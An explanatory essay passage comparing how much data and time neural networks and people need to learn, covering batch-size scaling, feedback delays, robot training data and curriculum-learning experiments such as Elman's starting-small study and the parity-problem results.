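A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered about 200 million miles. But the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, so comparing only driving practice makes the network look less data-efficient than it is.

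Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much people rely on what they already know. They disguised the things that players normally recognise in a simple platform game, such as ladders, keys and monsters. With the main visual clues hidden, the time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and many fell back on memorising moves. Most of these changes hardly affected a learning program that they tested on a smaller version of the game, because it had no prior knowledge of what objects such as ladders were for.

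When a network and a person both learn a game from a short period of play, the results are closer. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that learns to predict what will happen in a game and plans its moves from those predictions, played each of 26 Atari games for about two hours. According to the LessWrong essay, it beat the human baseline on 15 of them. It also failed badly on some games that need long, careful exploration, scoring 100 on one where people score about 70,000.

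But past experience doesn't explain the whole gap. Byrnes points out that nobody can take a general learning program, give it the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and reading, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. He argues that companies would have done this if they could, because it would be far easier than what they do now. The LessWrong essay's author accepts that some ideas are still missing but gives a 60% chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Such a network might not fit on a car's computer, since Tesla's current one has only 16 gigabytes of memory. This could explain why companies haven't built it, but Byrnes has the better evidence until someone does.

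Patel's strongest argument is that networks still learn new skills inefficiently after pretraining. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example answers and marking schemes. Companies advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic merger reports. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would practise a textbook problem once or twice.

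This shows what companies find worth paying for, which may be much more than a model needs to become competent. They want a product that works for millions of customers with unusual documents, and hardly anyone trains a new employee to that standard. Kim and colleagues also found that the usual methods waste data at this stage. Eight combined copies of a model, trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text with small batches and repeated passes, beat a single model trained on 73 billion tokens. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of their method, because the model with more data used its original settings, and small batches alone had already improved the 4-billion-token score considerably.

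Trained models can also learn from a prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*. A good model can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example, and it can use a new programming tool after reading the instructions once. This is about as fast as human learning, and the ability comes from pretraining on trillions of tokens, so the inefficient stage seems to produce an efficient learner. But what the model learns this way disappears with the prompt unless someone saves it, and a few pages of examples don't replace years of practice in a difficult profession. Whether models can retain what they learn this way is a separate problem from how many examples they need.

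### Does low sample efficiency prevent capability?

*AI Learning Efficiency*, an undated page on Wellesley College's website, argues that a system that is bad at learning can't be generally intelligent, and that the methods behind language models are fundamentally incompatible with learning language from only millions of words. The first claim depends on defining intelligence as fast learning. The second may be true, but the experiments on fixed data don't show it. In those experiments, researchers have found easy improvements wherever they have looked, but the gains are far smaller than the gap.

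For common work, poor data efficiency mostly makes training expensive. Suppose it costs $20,000 to teach a person to prepare one kind of tax return and $20 million to teach a network. If the network does the work of 5,000 people, its training costs $4,000 per worker replaced. If only 50 people do that work, the cost is $400,000 per worker, and the firm would do better to keep its staff. The LessWrong essay argues on similar grounds that networks could stay a hundred times less efficient than people and still automate jobs rapidly, leaving people with work that is rare or changes too fast for retraining.

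Patel largely agrees about common tasks, but he thinks many jobs regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. He'd bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. AI companies hope to overcome this limitation by automating AI research first and having the automated researchers find better ways to learn. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that data shortages would slow this process but not stop it.

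Money can't always buy the missing examples, though. A person might learn to handle a banking crisis by going through two. A network that needs a hundred won't have enough to train on, unless simulations are good enough or it can learn what it needs from a written account of those two.

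## Does a network need years of elapsed time to learn?

A network can need far more experience than a person and still finish learning much sooner. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 86,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1, counting a token as three-quarters of a word. Based on Meta's published figures of about 31 million chip-hours on up to 16,000 chips, training the largest version took roughly eleven weeks.

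Leading companies rarely publish how long their newest training runs take, but a few months is a common assumption. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), for example, calculates how large a run could get if it had to finish in three months.

Game-playing programs had already accumulated far more experience time than elapsed time. In 2019, DeepMind reported that its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, had trained for 14 days, with each version playing up to 200 years of the game. That year, OpenAI reported that its program for the team game Dota 2 had played about 45,000 years' worth of games in ten months. Computers can run a game faster than people play it and can run thousands of games at once.

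### Many copies, one update

A thousand copies of a network can each play a different game or read a different page at the same time. Each copy computes the gradient for its own examples, the computers average the thousand gradients, and every copy takes the same gradient step. The copies stay identical, and each one has learned from all the examples. Students can't combine their learning this way, because they can compare notes but can't average the changes in their brains.

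When copies of a network train in parallel on different examples, the thousandth copy improves each training step less than the second did. Each example gives a slightly different gradient, and averaging the gradients cancels out the differences. Once the average is close to the true gradient, more examples barely improve the step.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, estimated where this happens with the *gradient noise scale*:

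tr(S) / |G|²

*G* is the average gradient over all the data, and |G|² is its squared length. *S* is the covariance matrix, a table of how the gradients of single examples vary around that average, and tr(S) is the sum of the variances for all the weights. If the gradients vary a lot compared with the size of the average, the noise scale is high and a large batch is useful.

The one-weight network that guesses "sat" or "ran" shows how the noise scale changes during training. At the start, each "sat" gives a gradient of −0.5 and each "ran" gives +0.5. The average is −0.25 and the variance is 0.1875, so the noise scale is 0.1875 / 0.0625 = 3. By the time the network gives "sat" a probability of 70%, the average gradient is −0.05 but the variance hasn't changed, so the noise scale is 75. Early in training, a few examples are enough to show which way to change the weight, but detecting the last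 small errors takes a large sample.

McCandlish and colleagues saw the same growth in real networks, and also found that harder tasks tend to have larger noise scales. The largest efficient batch was about 20 images for a simple network that compressed and rebuilt pictures of house numbers, and over 10 million observations for Dota 2. A broad mix of hard tasks should therefore allow more parallel learning than one easy task, which would help anyone who wants to train general AI quickly.

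### Trading data for time

McCandlish and colleagues also found a simple relationship between the number of gradient steps and the number of examples that a network needs to reach a given level of skill:

(steps / minimum steps − 1) × (examples / minimum examples − 1) = 1

A network needs the fewest training steps when its batches are enormous and the fewest examples when they are tiny, so no run can reach both minimums. Dividing the minimum number of examples by the minimum number of steps gives the *critical batch size*, at which the network needs twice the minimum of each.

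For example, suppose that a language model needs at least 10 trillion tokens and at least 500,000 steps. Its critical batch is then 20 million tokens. If the developer adds chips so that every step takes two seconds whatever the batch size, the choices look like this:

| Batch (tokens) | Steps | Tokens used | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5.5 million | 11 trillion | 127 days |
| 20 million | 1 million | 20 trillion | 23 days |
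| 200 million | 550,000 | 110 trillion | 13 days |

Moving from the first row to the second nearly doubles the computation and shortens the run by 104 days, while moving from the second to the third multiplies the computation by 5.5 and saves only ten more days. However large the batches, the run can't take less than 11.6 days unless each step gets faster.

### Where larger batches stop helping

In language models, the noise scale was a poor guide to the critical batch. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch directly. They took copies of two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, saved at different points in training. They trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at different batch sizes to find the largest batch that didn't make the loss noticeably worse. This critical batch was close to zero at the start of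 training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens for both models. The noise scale had underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. Merrill and colleagues also trained the smaller model with a small batch that they doubled twice, and reached a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps.

In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data and doesn't depend on the size of the network. With a hundred times more data, batches can be ten times larger, so the number of training steps rises only tenfold.

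Small runs can use fairly large batches too. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens reached almost the same loss with every batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens.

The formula isn't exact. Bergsma and colleagues found that it fits worst for very small batches, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a version in which the best batch can be larger than a single example. A bigger problem, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, is that larger batches eventually need less data than smaller ones to reach a low loss when the learning rate is constant for most of a run, as it now is for many developers. The formula predicts the opposite. Their replacement formula still includes a minimum number of steps, so large batches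 can't remove the wait entirely.

Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a language model on mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem. From 64 to 1,024 problems per update, the model learned about equally well from each attempt, so doubling the batch size roughly halved the number of updates. This no longer held at 2,048 and 4,096 problems. The researchers had to raise the learning rate along with the batch size, because when they doubled only the batch size, the model needed 67% more attempts to reach the same score.

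All these measurements apply to training with plenty of fresh data. When a network has to reread a limited amount of text, small batches work better, which is why Min arrived at 22.6 years for a very large network. Her network with 1.5 billion weights did best with batches of about 260,000 tokens, an eighth or less of what developers of similar models normally use. She tried several ways to combine the benefits of small batches with the speed of large ones, but none helped consistently. But better protection against memorising doubled the best batch size for her two smaller networks, so small batches may work better partly because the networks lack other protection.

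Her figure of 22.6 years also depends on rereading 10 trillion tokens. A person encounters roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. At 260,000 tokens per step, one pass through that much text takes about 770 steps, and a thousand passes take 770,000, or 18 days at two seconds a step. So if someone finds a way for a network to learn from a human amount of text by rereading it many times, the rereading needn't take years.

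Hardware also limits how much training fits into a given time, because chips have to exchange results at every step. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* calculates that with 2024 hardware, a three-month run would start to waste much of its computing power above 10^28 operations, and a run of 10^31 would be impossible. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 4 × 10^25 operations. Faster connections or methods that allow larger batches would raise both limits.

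### Could a machine live through thirty years in 140 days?

Today's networks may learn very differently from the brain. In his 2021 essay *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Steven Byrnes supposes that they do, and that researchers will one day work out the brain's learning algorithm. He then estimates how long it would take to run that algorithm from birth to adulthood.

He starts from an estimate that matching the brain takes 10^15 operations per second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a whole upbringing takes

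10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations.

Forecasters estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years, a figure they call the lifetime anchor. AlphaStar's training used about 10^23 operations in 14 days. At the same rate, 10^24 operations would take 140 days, or 12 million seconds. A machine that fitted 30 years of experience into that time would go through about 80 seconds of experience every second.

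Chips have improved a lot since then. At the average rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 training run, 10^24 operations would take about two days. The 10^15 figure is very uncertain, but even if the brain needs a hundred times more, the same chips would take about seven months.

Byrnes is less sure that engineers could spread a brain-like algorithm over so many chips. AlphaStar's training divided up easily, but a brain is one big network whose parts constantly exchange signals. A comparison from 2015 suggested that supercomputers couldn't move data fast enough to run one even at normal speed. If that limit held, training might take decades.

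He thinks it would probably be much faster. Most connections in the brain are short, so if each chip simulated one small block of brain, most signals would never leave the chip. He estimates that this would cut the traffic between chips about a thousandfold. He adds that chips are around 10 million times faster than nerve cells, and that the brain itself must be highly parallel. So even if engineers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up the work, the machine would still run 100 times faster than a person. He calls his estimates rough and says he isn't an expert on parallel computing.

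Besides running one life faster, developers might run many lives at once, with ten copies of a brain-like learner each studying a different subject for a month. Developers can combine what copies of today's networks learn by averaging their gradients, but nobody knows whether that would work with the brain's algorithm. Animals never do it, but that is little evidence against it, because they have no way to copy or merge their brains. Merging would help less with subjects that build on each other, since a copy that can't add yet won't get much out of algebra. Even if merging failed completely, Byrnes's figure of 140 days would still hold, because he calculated it for a single life.

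### The case that learning has to be slow

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, make the most detailed argument that elapsed time is a serious obstacle. They think people learn nearly everything that matters by doing it, seeing the result and trying again, and that this takes about thirty years for a skilled job. A faster computer doesn't help if each attempt depends on a physical process that can't be sped up. In their example, a chef gets better by baking a hundred soufflés in a row, and a robot chef would have to wait just as long for each one to rise. If machines that learn like people appeared shortly before 2043, they wouldn't be ready for work until about 2073.

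Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 40% chance that developers will get round this in time, and suspect that even 40% is too high. Their forecast multiplies this by nine other probabilities, covering such things as cheap computing, capable robots and the absence of a major war:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0040

Their total is 0.4%. Someone who completely rejects their argument about learning but accepts everything else would change the 0.40 to 1, which raises the total to only 1.0%. The lowest factor is the 16% for running such a system at an affordable cost. Their target is also stricter than general AI in the sense used here, because it includes physical work and requires the system to be about as cheap as human labour.

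Their argument about learning is weaker than it looks. As evidence that practice beats study, they mention programs that learned games by playing against themselves and became better than programs trained on human games. But they also note that one of these programs, AlphaZero, played 44 million games in nine hours, so its trial and error took very little time.

The soufflés wouldn't take long either. At 45 minutes each, a hundred in a row take 75 hours. A human apprentice needs months because the kitchen has other dishes to make and the apprentice has to sleep. With ten ovens, the robot could bake ten rounds of ten in under eight hours, although it would learn somewhat less because it could only change the recipe between rounds.

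Self-driving cars are a better example for their side. Practice on real roads is slow and expensive, and when they wrote in 2023, Waymo had been working on the problem for 14 years without matching human drivers. Most of that time wasn't spent calculating gradients, because engineers had to put cars on the road, collect data, retrain the network and send the cars out again to find its remaining mistakes.

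### The wait that extra copies can't remove

If each update depends on the results of the one before, then

elapsed time ≥ number of updates in sequence × feedback delay.

The *feedback delay* is the time between an action and a result that the network can learn from. Running more copies of the network can make each update more accurate, but it can't shorten this delay.

| Feedback delay | 100 updates | 1,000 updates | 10,000 updates |
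|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 1.7 hours | 17 hours | 7 days |
| One hour | 4 days | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| One day | 3 months | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| 30 days | 8 years | 82 years | 820 years |

With feedback after an hour, 10,000 updates are manageable. With feedback after a day, they take longer than a human childhood.

How bad this is depends on how many updates a skill needs, and the number can be quite small. Li and colleagues followed most of their runs for about 160,000 attempts. The largest batch that still learned efficiently had 1,024 problems with eight attempts each, so 160,000 attempts would give only about 20 updates. If each attempt had taken a day to score, 20 updates would have fitted into three weeks. But this would require running 8,192 day-long attempts at the same time, and batches that large would be hard to arrange for slow tasks. The model had also learned a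 great deal in pretraining, and the runs covered only mathematics. A wide range of new skills could need many more updates.

### Ways to shorten the wait

The most obvious solution is to simulate the task. A computer can simulate a year of a factory's operation in an afternoon. But the network learns whatever the simulation contains, including its mistakes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that building an accurate model of the world is a large part of what a self-driving system has to learn. Simulation works best where people already know the rules, as in chess, and worst where the outcome depends on how people react.

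Developers can also use an early sign of success instead of waiting for the final result. A drug company might score a treatment by a blood test after a week rather than by survival after five years. This cuts the delay by a factor of 260, but it only helps if the blood test predicts survival. Reinforcement learning makes the test less reliable as a guide, because training pushes the network towards whatever raises the score, including treatments that improve the test result without helping the patient. Somebody has to keep checking the early sign against the final result, though perhaps a few times rather than thousands.

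Another option is to train on short tasks and hope that the skills carry over to long ones. Much of a year-long project consists of things that take an hour, such as reading a report or fixing a bug. The research organisation METR has found that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has grown steadily, which suggests that at least some skills carry over. The skills least likely to carry over are those that short tasks rarely require, such as noticing in March that a decision from the previous June was a mistake.

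Finally, training can continue while results are pending. If feedback takes a day, a developer could start a new group of attempts every hour and update the network every hour with whatever results have come in. That allows 24 updates a day instead of one. Li and colleagues used a milder version of this, in which the model kept producing new attempts while training continued. But each result comes from an older version of the network, up to 24 updates out of date in this example, so it may be about mistakes that the network no longer makes. And if a new idea takes a day to test, the result will still take a day under any schedule.

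These methods work better when the network has already learned a lot. Histories, court judgments and medical records describe actions whose effects took years to appear. A network can process these records in seconds, so it has to wait only for lessons that nobody has written down.

### Do robots need 100,000 years of practice?

Robots can't learn much from written records, because few people have written down physical details such as exactly how hard to squeeze a tomato. In August 2025, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg argued in the journal *Science Robotics* that his field has a "100,000-year data gap". A person would need about that long to read the text used to train a large language model, and robots have no comparable supply of data. He doubted that the usual sources could fill the gap. Videos don't show the exact movements and forces. Simulation has worked well for running and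 acrobatics, but much less well for handling objects. A person operating a robot by remote control produces only eight hours of data in eight hours of work.

Robots are held back by too little experience, not by the feedback delay. A robot can detect within about ten seconds whether it has picked up a cup, so 10,000 updates in sequence would take only 28 hours. Many robots can gather experience at once, so a hundred thousand of them working around the clock would collect 100,000 years of data in one year.

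Nobody had anything close to 100,000 years of data on handling real objects in 2025. That November, the company Generalist AI reported 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, and said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take nearly 1,700 years. It would take about eleven years if the rate doubled every year, and a little over four if it grew tenfold every year.

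Self-driving cars have come further because they can earn money while they collect data. At an average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's 200 million miles amount to over 1,100 years of driving. Goldberg recommends the same approach for other robots. Engineers would use conventional methods to make a robot good enough for one paid job, such as sorting parcels, and the robot would gather data as it worked.

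Simulated data is much faster to produce. In March 2025, Nvidia said it had generated the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours, nearly 600 times faster than real time. With a thousand times as many computers, generating 100,000 years of demonstrations would take about two months. But simulated practice doesn't always carry over to real machines. In 2019, OpenAI gave a robot hand about 13,000 years of simulated practice with a Rubik's cube, and the real hand solved only about a fifth of the hardest scrambles. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe a DeepMind robot from 2023 that often tripped on flat ground despite extensive practice in a detailed simulation.

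The 100,000 years may also be the wrong target, because the figure is based on how much data language models use, not on how much practice handling objects requires. People are awake for a total of less than 13 years before the age of twenty, and in that time they can learn to cook, drive and tie shoelaces. A robot that starts with a network already trained on text and video might need far less than 100,000 years of practice. Byrnes expected in 2021 that AI could learn mainly from videos, books and virtual environments, with a little practice in the real world at the end. He noted that people easily do the reverse, quickly learning to get around in virtual reality after a lifetime in the real world.

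If general AI means AI that can do cognitive work, it doesn't need hands, so a shortage of robot data would delay robots more than it would delay general AI. But some office work has much slower feedback than picking up a cup. For example, a manager who hires the wrong person may not find out for a year.

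## Does learning easy material first help a network?

Even if we can train a network on a library's worth of text in a few weeks, the order of the text might still matter. Researchers have been testing since the early 1990s whether networks need to start with easy material, and the first results suggested they do.

### What makes up a curriculum

*Curriculum learning* means training a network on easier examples first and harder ones later. A *difficulty score* ranks the examples, and a *pacing rule* sets how many of them, starting from the easiest, the network can train on at each stage. For example, training might begin with the easiest fifth of the data and add the rest steadily until halfway through training, after which every batch is a random sample of the full dataset.

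The score can come from people, who might count short sentences as easier than long ones. It can also come from another network that has already trained on the same data in shuffled order. An example then counts as easy if that network learned it early or has a low loss on it.

There are three common variants:

- Reversed order, or *anti-curriculum*, starts with the hardest examples.
- Random order with a growing data set keeps the pacing rule but ignores difficulty, so the network starts with a small random part of the data.
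- *Self-paced learning* updates the difficulty scores during training, according to how well the network is doing on each example at the time.

The random version is a useful control. If it works as well as easy-first training, the benefit comes from starting with less data rather than with easy data.

### The case for starting small

In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) suggested that people can learn something as complicated as language because they start while their brains are immature. His evidence came from a network that read sentences in a made-up language, one word at a time, and predicted the next word. The language had about two dozen words, such as "boys", "chase" and "who". The network was *recurrent*, meaning that its internal state after each word was fed back in with the next word. This gave it the short-term memory it needed for sentences like "boys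 who chase dogs see girls", where the verb must be "see" rather than "sees" to agree with "boys", four words earlier.

When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it failed. It sometimes made a verb agree with a distant subject but not with a nearby one, as in "the boys who the girl chase see the dog". He tried different starting weights, network designs and training settings, and it still failed.

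He then sorted the sentences into five phases. The network made five passes through 10,000 simple sentences, then five through a new set in which a quarter of the sentences were complex, and so on until the last set contained only complex ones. This time it learned the language and generalized to sentences it hadn't trained on. It scored 0.852 on a measure of how closely its predictions matched the real frequencies of the next word, where 1 is perfect.

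Children don't get their sentences in this order, because adults use complicated grammar around them from the beginning. But a child's memory does change, so Elman ran a second experiment in which the language stayed the same and the network's memory grew. He first wiped the memory after every three or four words, then lengthened the gap in stages until he stopped wiping it at all. The first phase took 12 passes instead of five, but the network ended up just as good.

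His explanation was that both methods hide the long sentences at first. Four things determine the next word in this language: the type of word, whether it is singular or plural, whether a verb takes an object, and how deeply clauses are nested. Simple sentences involve only the first three. A network that has already learned these can settle on far fewer wrong solutions when it meets the fourth.

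But Elman also described a case where starting small does harm. Suppose a network has to output 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. There are four possible examples. If training leaves out the one where both inputs are 1, the other three also fit a simpler rule, "output 1 if either input is 1". The network learns that rule and typically can't change its weights to fit the missing example when it is added later.

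### A replication that came out the other way

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, repeated the sorting experiment with the same kind of network and got the opposite result. They trained 240 networks on six versions of the language. One version had only rules of grammar. The other five added rules about meaning, for example that only dogs bark and only people can walk a dog. These five differed in how often the rules about meaning also linked a clause to the noun it described.

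Half of the networks trained on a mixture with 75% complex sentences from the start. The other half began with simple sentences and worked up to the same mixture. Both groups made 26 passes through 10,000 sentences. Easy-first training didn't do better on any of the six versions, and it did clearly worse overall. Among the five versions with rules about meaning, its disadvantage was largest where clauses and nouns were most closely linked, as they are in English.

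Rohde and Plaut then looked for conditions that would favour easy-first training and found one, a language in which every sentence was complex and its inner clauses were unrelated to the rest of it. Easy-first training cut the error on this language from 0.105 to 0.064. The network had to remember a word while reading others that gave no hint of it, and they thought natural language was nothing like that.

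The training settings probably explain why Elman's original network failed on the full language. Elman started with random weights between −0.001 and 0.001, so small that hardly any signal gets through the network at first. Rohde and Plaut used weights between −1 and 1 and changed several other settings too. When they used settings like Elman's, the error was more than twenty times higher whichever order they used. Even then, starting with the full language was slightly better, so they never reproduced the benefit of starting small.

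Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, found that their networks didn't need a limited memory either. As the language became more like English, limiting memory and limiting the input to simple sentences both hindered learning. Their explanation is that recurrent networks already learn from easy to hard by themselves, picking up links between neighbouring words before longer ones. A network that gets only simple sentences at first also develops ways of representing them that it has to rebuild later.

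These experiments remove the main evidence that a network has to be immature to learn grammar. They don't show that order never matters, because the networks and the language were tiny.

### Squares before rectangles

The name "curriculum learning" comes from *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009), which begins with the comparison to childhood: "Humans need about two decades to be trained as fully functional adults".

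They also gave a formal definition. Let *P(z)* be how often example *z* occurs in the final training data. At each stage of a curriculum, the network sees *z* with a probability proportional to

W(z) × P(z),

where *W(z)* is a weight between 0 and 1. The weights start high for easy examples and low for hard ones, and all of them reach 1 by the end. No weight may ever fall, and the variety of the examples, measured by their entropy, has to keep rising. So under this definition, a curriculum adds harder material without dropping the easy material. The five phases of the 1993 experiment wouldn't qualify, because the last one contained no simple sentences.

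In their main image experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart in small grey pictures. They started with an easy set that contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. After between 0 and 128 passes through it, they switched to the full set, with a limit of 256 passes in total. They repeated this with 20 different sets of starting weights. The networks that switched latest, after 128 passes, made the fewest mistakes on new pictures.

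These networks had seen more pictures than those trained only on the full set, which could have explained the result. So Bengio and colleagues also trained networks on both sets mixed together. These did about as well as networks that switched after 16 passes, and significantly worse than those that switched after 128. The order seems to have mattered here, but the pictures were artificial, and the easy set was designed by hand to contain the purest examples of each shape.

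### Thousands of orders for ordinary photographs

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, ran a much larger test, training more than 25,000 networks to recognise what was in a photograph. For each of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they combined 180 pacing rules with three orders (easy first, hard first and random) and ran every combination three times. They also trained 540 networks on shuffled data with no pacing rule.

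With 35,200 training steps, or about 100 passes through the pictures, the three orders did about equally well. Many of the pacing rules beat the average network trained on shuffled data, but among 180 rules, a few will look good by luck. To allow for this, Wu and colleagues divided the 540 runs on shuffled data into 180 groups of three and compared the curricula with the best group. No curriculum was significantly better than that group.

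Training on hard pictures first made the networks learn difficult pictures sooner, but they ended up no better or worse. Wu and colleagues also looked at 142 combinations of network design and training method without a curriculum, and found that similar networks learned the pictures in a similar order. So networks trained on shuffled photographs also seem to learn the easy ones before the hard ones on their own, as Rohde and Plaut had argued for language.

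The first of two exceptions was very short training. Easy-first training beat the other methods in runs of 1,760 steps, or five passes, and its advantage was larger in runs of 352 steps, the equivalent of one pass. In the shortest runs, random order with a growing data set also beat ordinary training, so some of the benefit must have come from repeating a small set of pictures instead of seeing every picture once.

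The other exception was mislabelled data. Wu and colleagues shuffled the labels on 20% to 80% of the pictures, so that a picture of a cat might have the label "truck". Easy-first training won by a wide margin at every level, because mislabelled pictures are hard to learn and so come last. But with 20% and 60% wrong labels, the best pacing rules never added the mislabelled pictures to the training set, so a developer could get the same benefit by deleting them.

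On larger collections of food photographs, too, learning easy material first gave no benefit in long training but some benefit in short training or with unreliable labels. Wu and colleagues warn against extending their results to very different tasks. They also fixed the difficulty scores before training, so they didn't test self-paced learning. Large language models see most of their text only once or a few times, so very short training is not unusual, but whether learning easy material first helps them has to be measured separately.

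### When can order change the final result?

Theory explains why a curriculum might improve only the early stages of training. A loss is *convex* if its graph is shaped like a single bowl, as it is for the one-weight network that guesses "sat" or "ran". Starting with easy examples might get such a network to the bottom faster, but enough training on all the data will get it there whichever examples it saw first.

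A convex experiment by Bengio and colleagues shows the effect on speed. A simple classifier saw 200 examples once each, and some of the inputs were irrelevant to the answer. The classifier made fewer mistakes at the end if the examples with the fewest irrelevant inputs switched on came first. Because 200 examples is a very short run, the experiment measured how well the classifier performed at that point, not how well it would eventually perform.

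Large networks have losses with many valleys, and going downhill leads only to the bottom of whichever valley the network is in. For example, suppose that a network with one weight *w* has the loss

(w² − 1)² + 0.3w + 0.5.

There is a good valley near w = −1.04, where the loss is 0.19, and a worse one near w = 0.96, where it is 0.79. A small hill near w = 0.08 separates them. If training starts at w = 0.5 and takes small steps, the network settles in the worse valley.

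Now suppose that the easy examples alone have the loss (w + 1)², which is lowest at −1. Training on them first carries the network over the hill, and training on the full data then takes it to the good valley. But if the easy examples had the loss (w − 1)², the same curriculum would move a network that started at −0.5 into the worse valley, when training on the full data alone would have taken it to the good one. Something similar happened to the network that learned "either input is 1".

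Bengio and colleagues thought that a good curriculum first smooths the landscape, so that easy examples reveal its overall shape and harder ones restore the details once the network is in a good region. Simulated annealing, which Gopnik compares to childhood, is also meant to avoid settling too early. But smoothing helps only if some valleys are much better than others, and the results with ordinary photographs suggest that the valleys networks usually reach when trained on them are about equally good.

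### A hundred switches and one lamp

The order of the material makes an enormous difference for one type of problem. Suppose a wall has 100 switches, and only three of them control a lamp. Flipping any one of those three always changes the light, as with the two switches on a staircase. A network is trained on many random settings of all 100 switches, each labelled with whether the lamp is on or off, and has to learn to predict the lamp's state.

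If every switch is up half of the time, the lamp is on in exactly half of the cases where a given one of the three is up, just as it is for any of the 97 switches that do nothing. Knowing the positions of two of the three doesn't help predict the lamp either. Gradient descent normally works by using small clues to find larger ones, and here there are no small clues.

Mathematicians call this a *parity* problem. Write +1 for a switch that is up and −1 for one that is down. The lamp's state is then the product of the *k* switches that matter, with +1 for on and −1 for off. Suppose that the switches are independent and that each has the average value *m*. To find the covariance between one relevant switch and the lamp, we take the average of their product and subtract the product of their averages. The relevant switch appears twice in the first of these and cancels out, since both (+1)² and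 (−1)² are 1. That leaves k − 1 switches:

covariance = m^(k−1) − m × m^k = m^(k−1)(1 − m²).

With balanced switches, *m* is 0 and so is the covariance. If the switches are up 75% of the time, *m* is 0.5, and for three relevant switches the covariance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The lamp is on 62.5% of the time when a relevant switch is up and 37.5% of the time when it is down. For an irrelevant switch, the lamp is on 56.25% of the time either way. So counting how often the lamp is on with each switch up and down is enough to find the three relevant switches.

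The bias must be stronger when more switches are relevant. With 20 relevant switches and m = 0.5, the covariance is only about 0.0000014. It is largest when m² = (k − 1)/(k + 1). For 20 relevant switches, this gives m of about 0.95 and a covariance of 0.037. To tell a relevant switch from an irrelevant one reliably by counting (with a gap of five standard errors), we would need about 1,600 examples at m = 0.95 and about 9 trillion at m = 0.5.

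Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, tried this with a real network that had 100 inputs, 20 of which mattered, and 100 hidden units. They first trained it on examples where each input was +1 with a probability of 39/40 (m = 0.95), then switched to balanced examples. The network solved the problem within 16,000 epochs. When trained only on balanced examples, it was still no better than guessing after 25,000 epochs.

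During the first phase, the network's error on balanced examples stayed at the level of guessing, then dropped quickly to zero after the switch. Someone who tested it only on balanced examples would have thought the first phase was a waste of time.

But the biased examples alone weren't enough. A typical biased example has only two or three inputs at −1, whereas a balanced one has about 50, so the network hadn't learned how to handle so many. Examples can also be too easy. Cornacchia and Mossel found that training on a problem with 10 relevant inputs took too long to finish if each input was +1 with a probability of 0.999, presumably because nearly all the examples looked the same.

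Parity is hard for gradient descent, but not for every learner. A person standing at the wall could flip one switch at a time and find the right ones after at most 100 flips. Gaussian elimination, a standard way to solve simultaneous equations, needs only about as many random examples as there are switches, if none of the answers are wrong. So a curriculum makes up for a weakness of gradient descent.

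### What the theorems prove

Cornacchia and Mossel also proved that the two-phase method works for problems of any size. Their theorem has two versions, both for a network with one hidden layer. The problem has *d* inputs, *k* of them relevant, and the final error is at most *e*. The sizes leave out constants and logarithms, and the totals treat *e* as fixed.

| | Hinge loss | Covariance loss |
|---|---|---|
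| Conditions | k and d even, k at most d/2 | k even, k at most d |
| Hidden units | d² | k |
| Batch size | d^10 / e² | d²k³ / e² |
| Training steps | d^6 / e² | k^4 / e² |
| Total computation | d^19 | d³k^8 |

The hinge loss is common for yes-or-no problems, while the covariance loss is unusual and makes the proof easier. Neither total has *k* in an exponent. This matters because, for gradient descent on balanced examples alone, with limited precision, the computation needed grows like *d* to a power proportional to *k*. With many relevant inputs, that quickly becomes impossible for a network of any design.

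The theorems assume that the inputs are independent, that training adjusts one layer and then the other, and that the starting weights and learning rates are those specified in the proofs. The bounds are also very loose. For 100 inputs, d^19 is 10^38 operations, which nobody could run, yet the experiment with 100 inputs worked on a small network. So the theorems describe how the required computation grows, but aren't useful for predicting how much a particular run will need.

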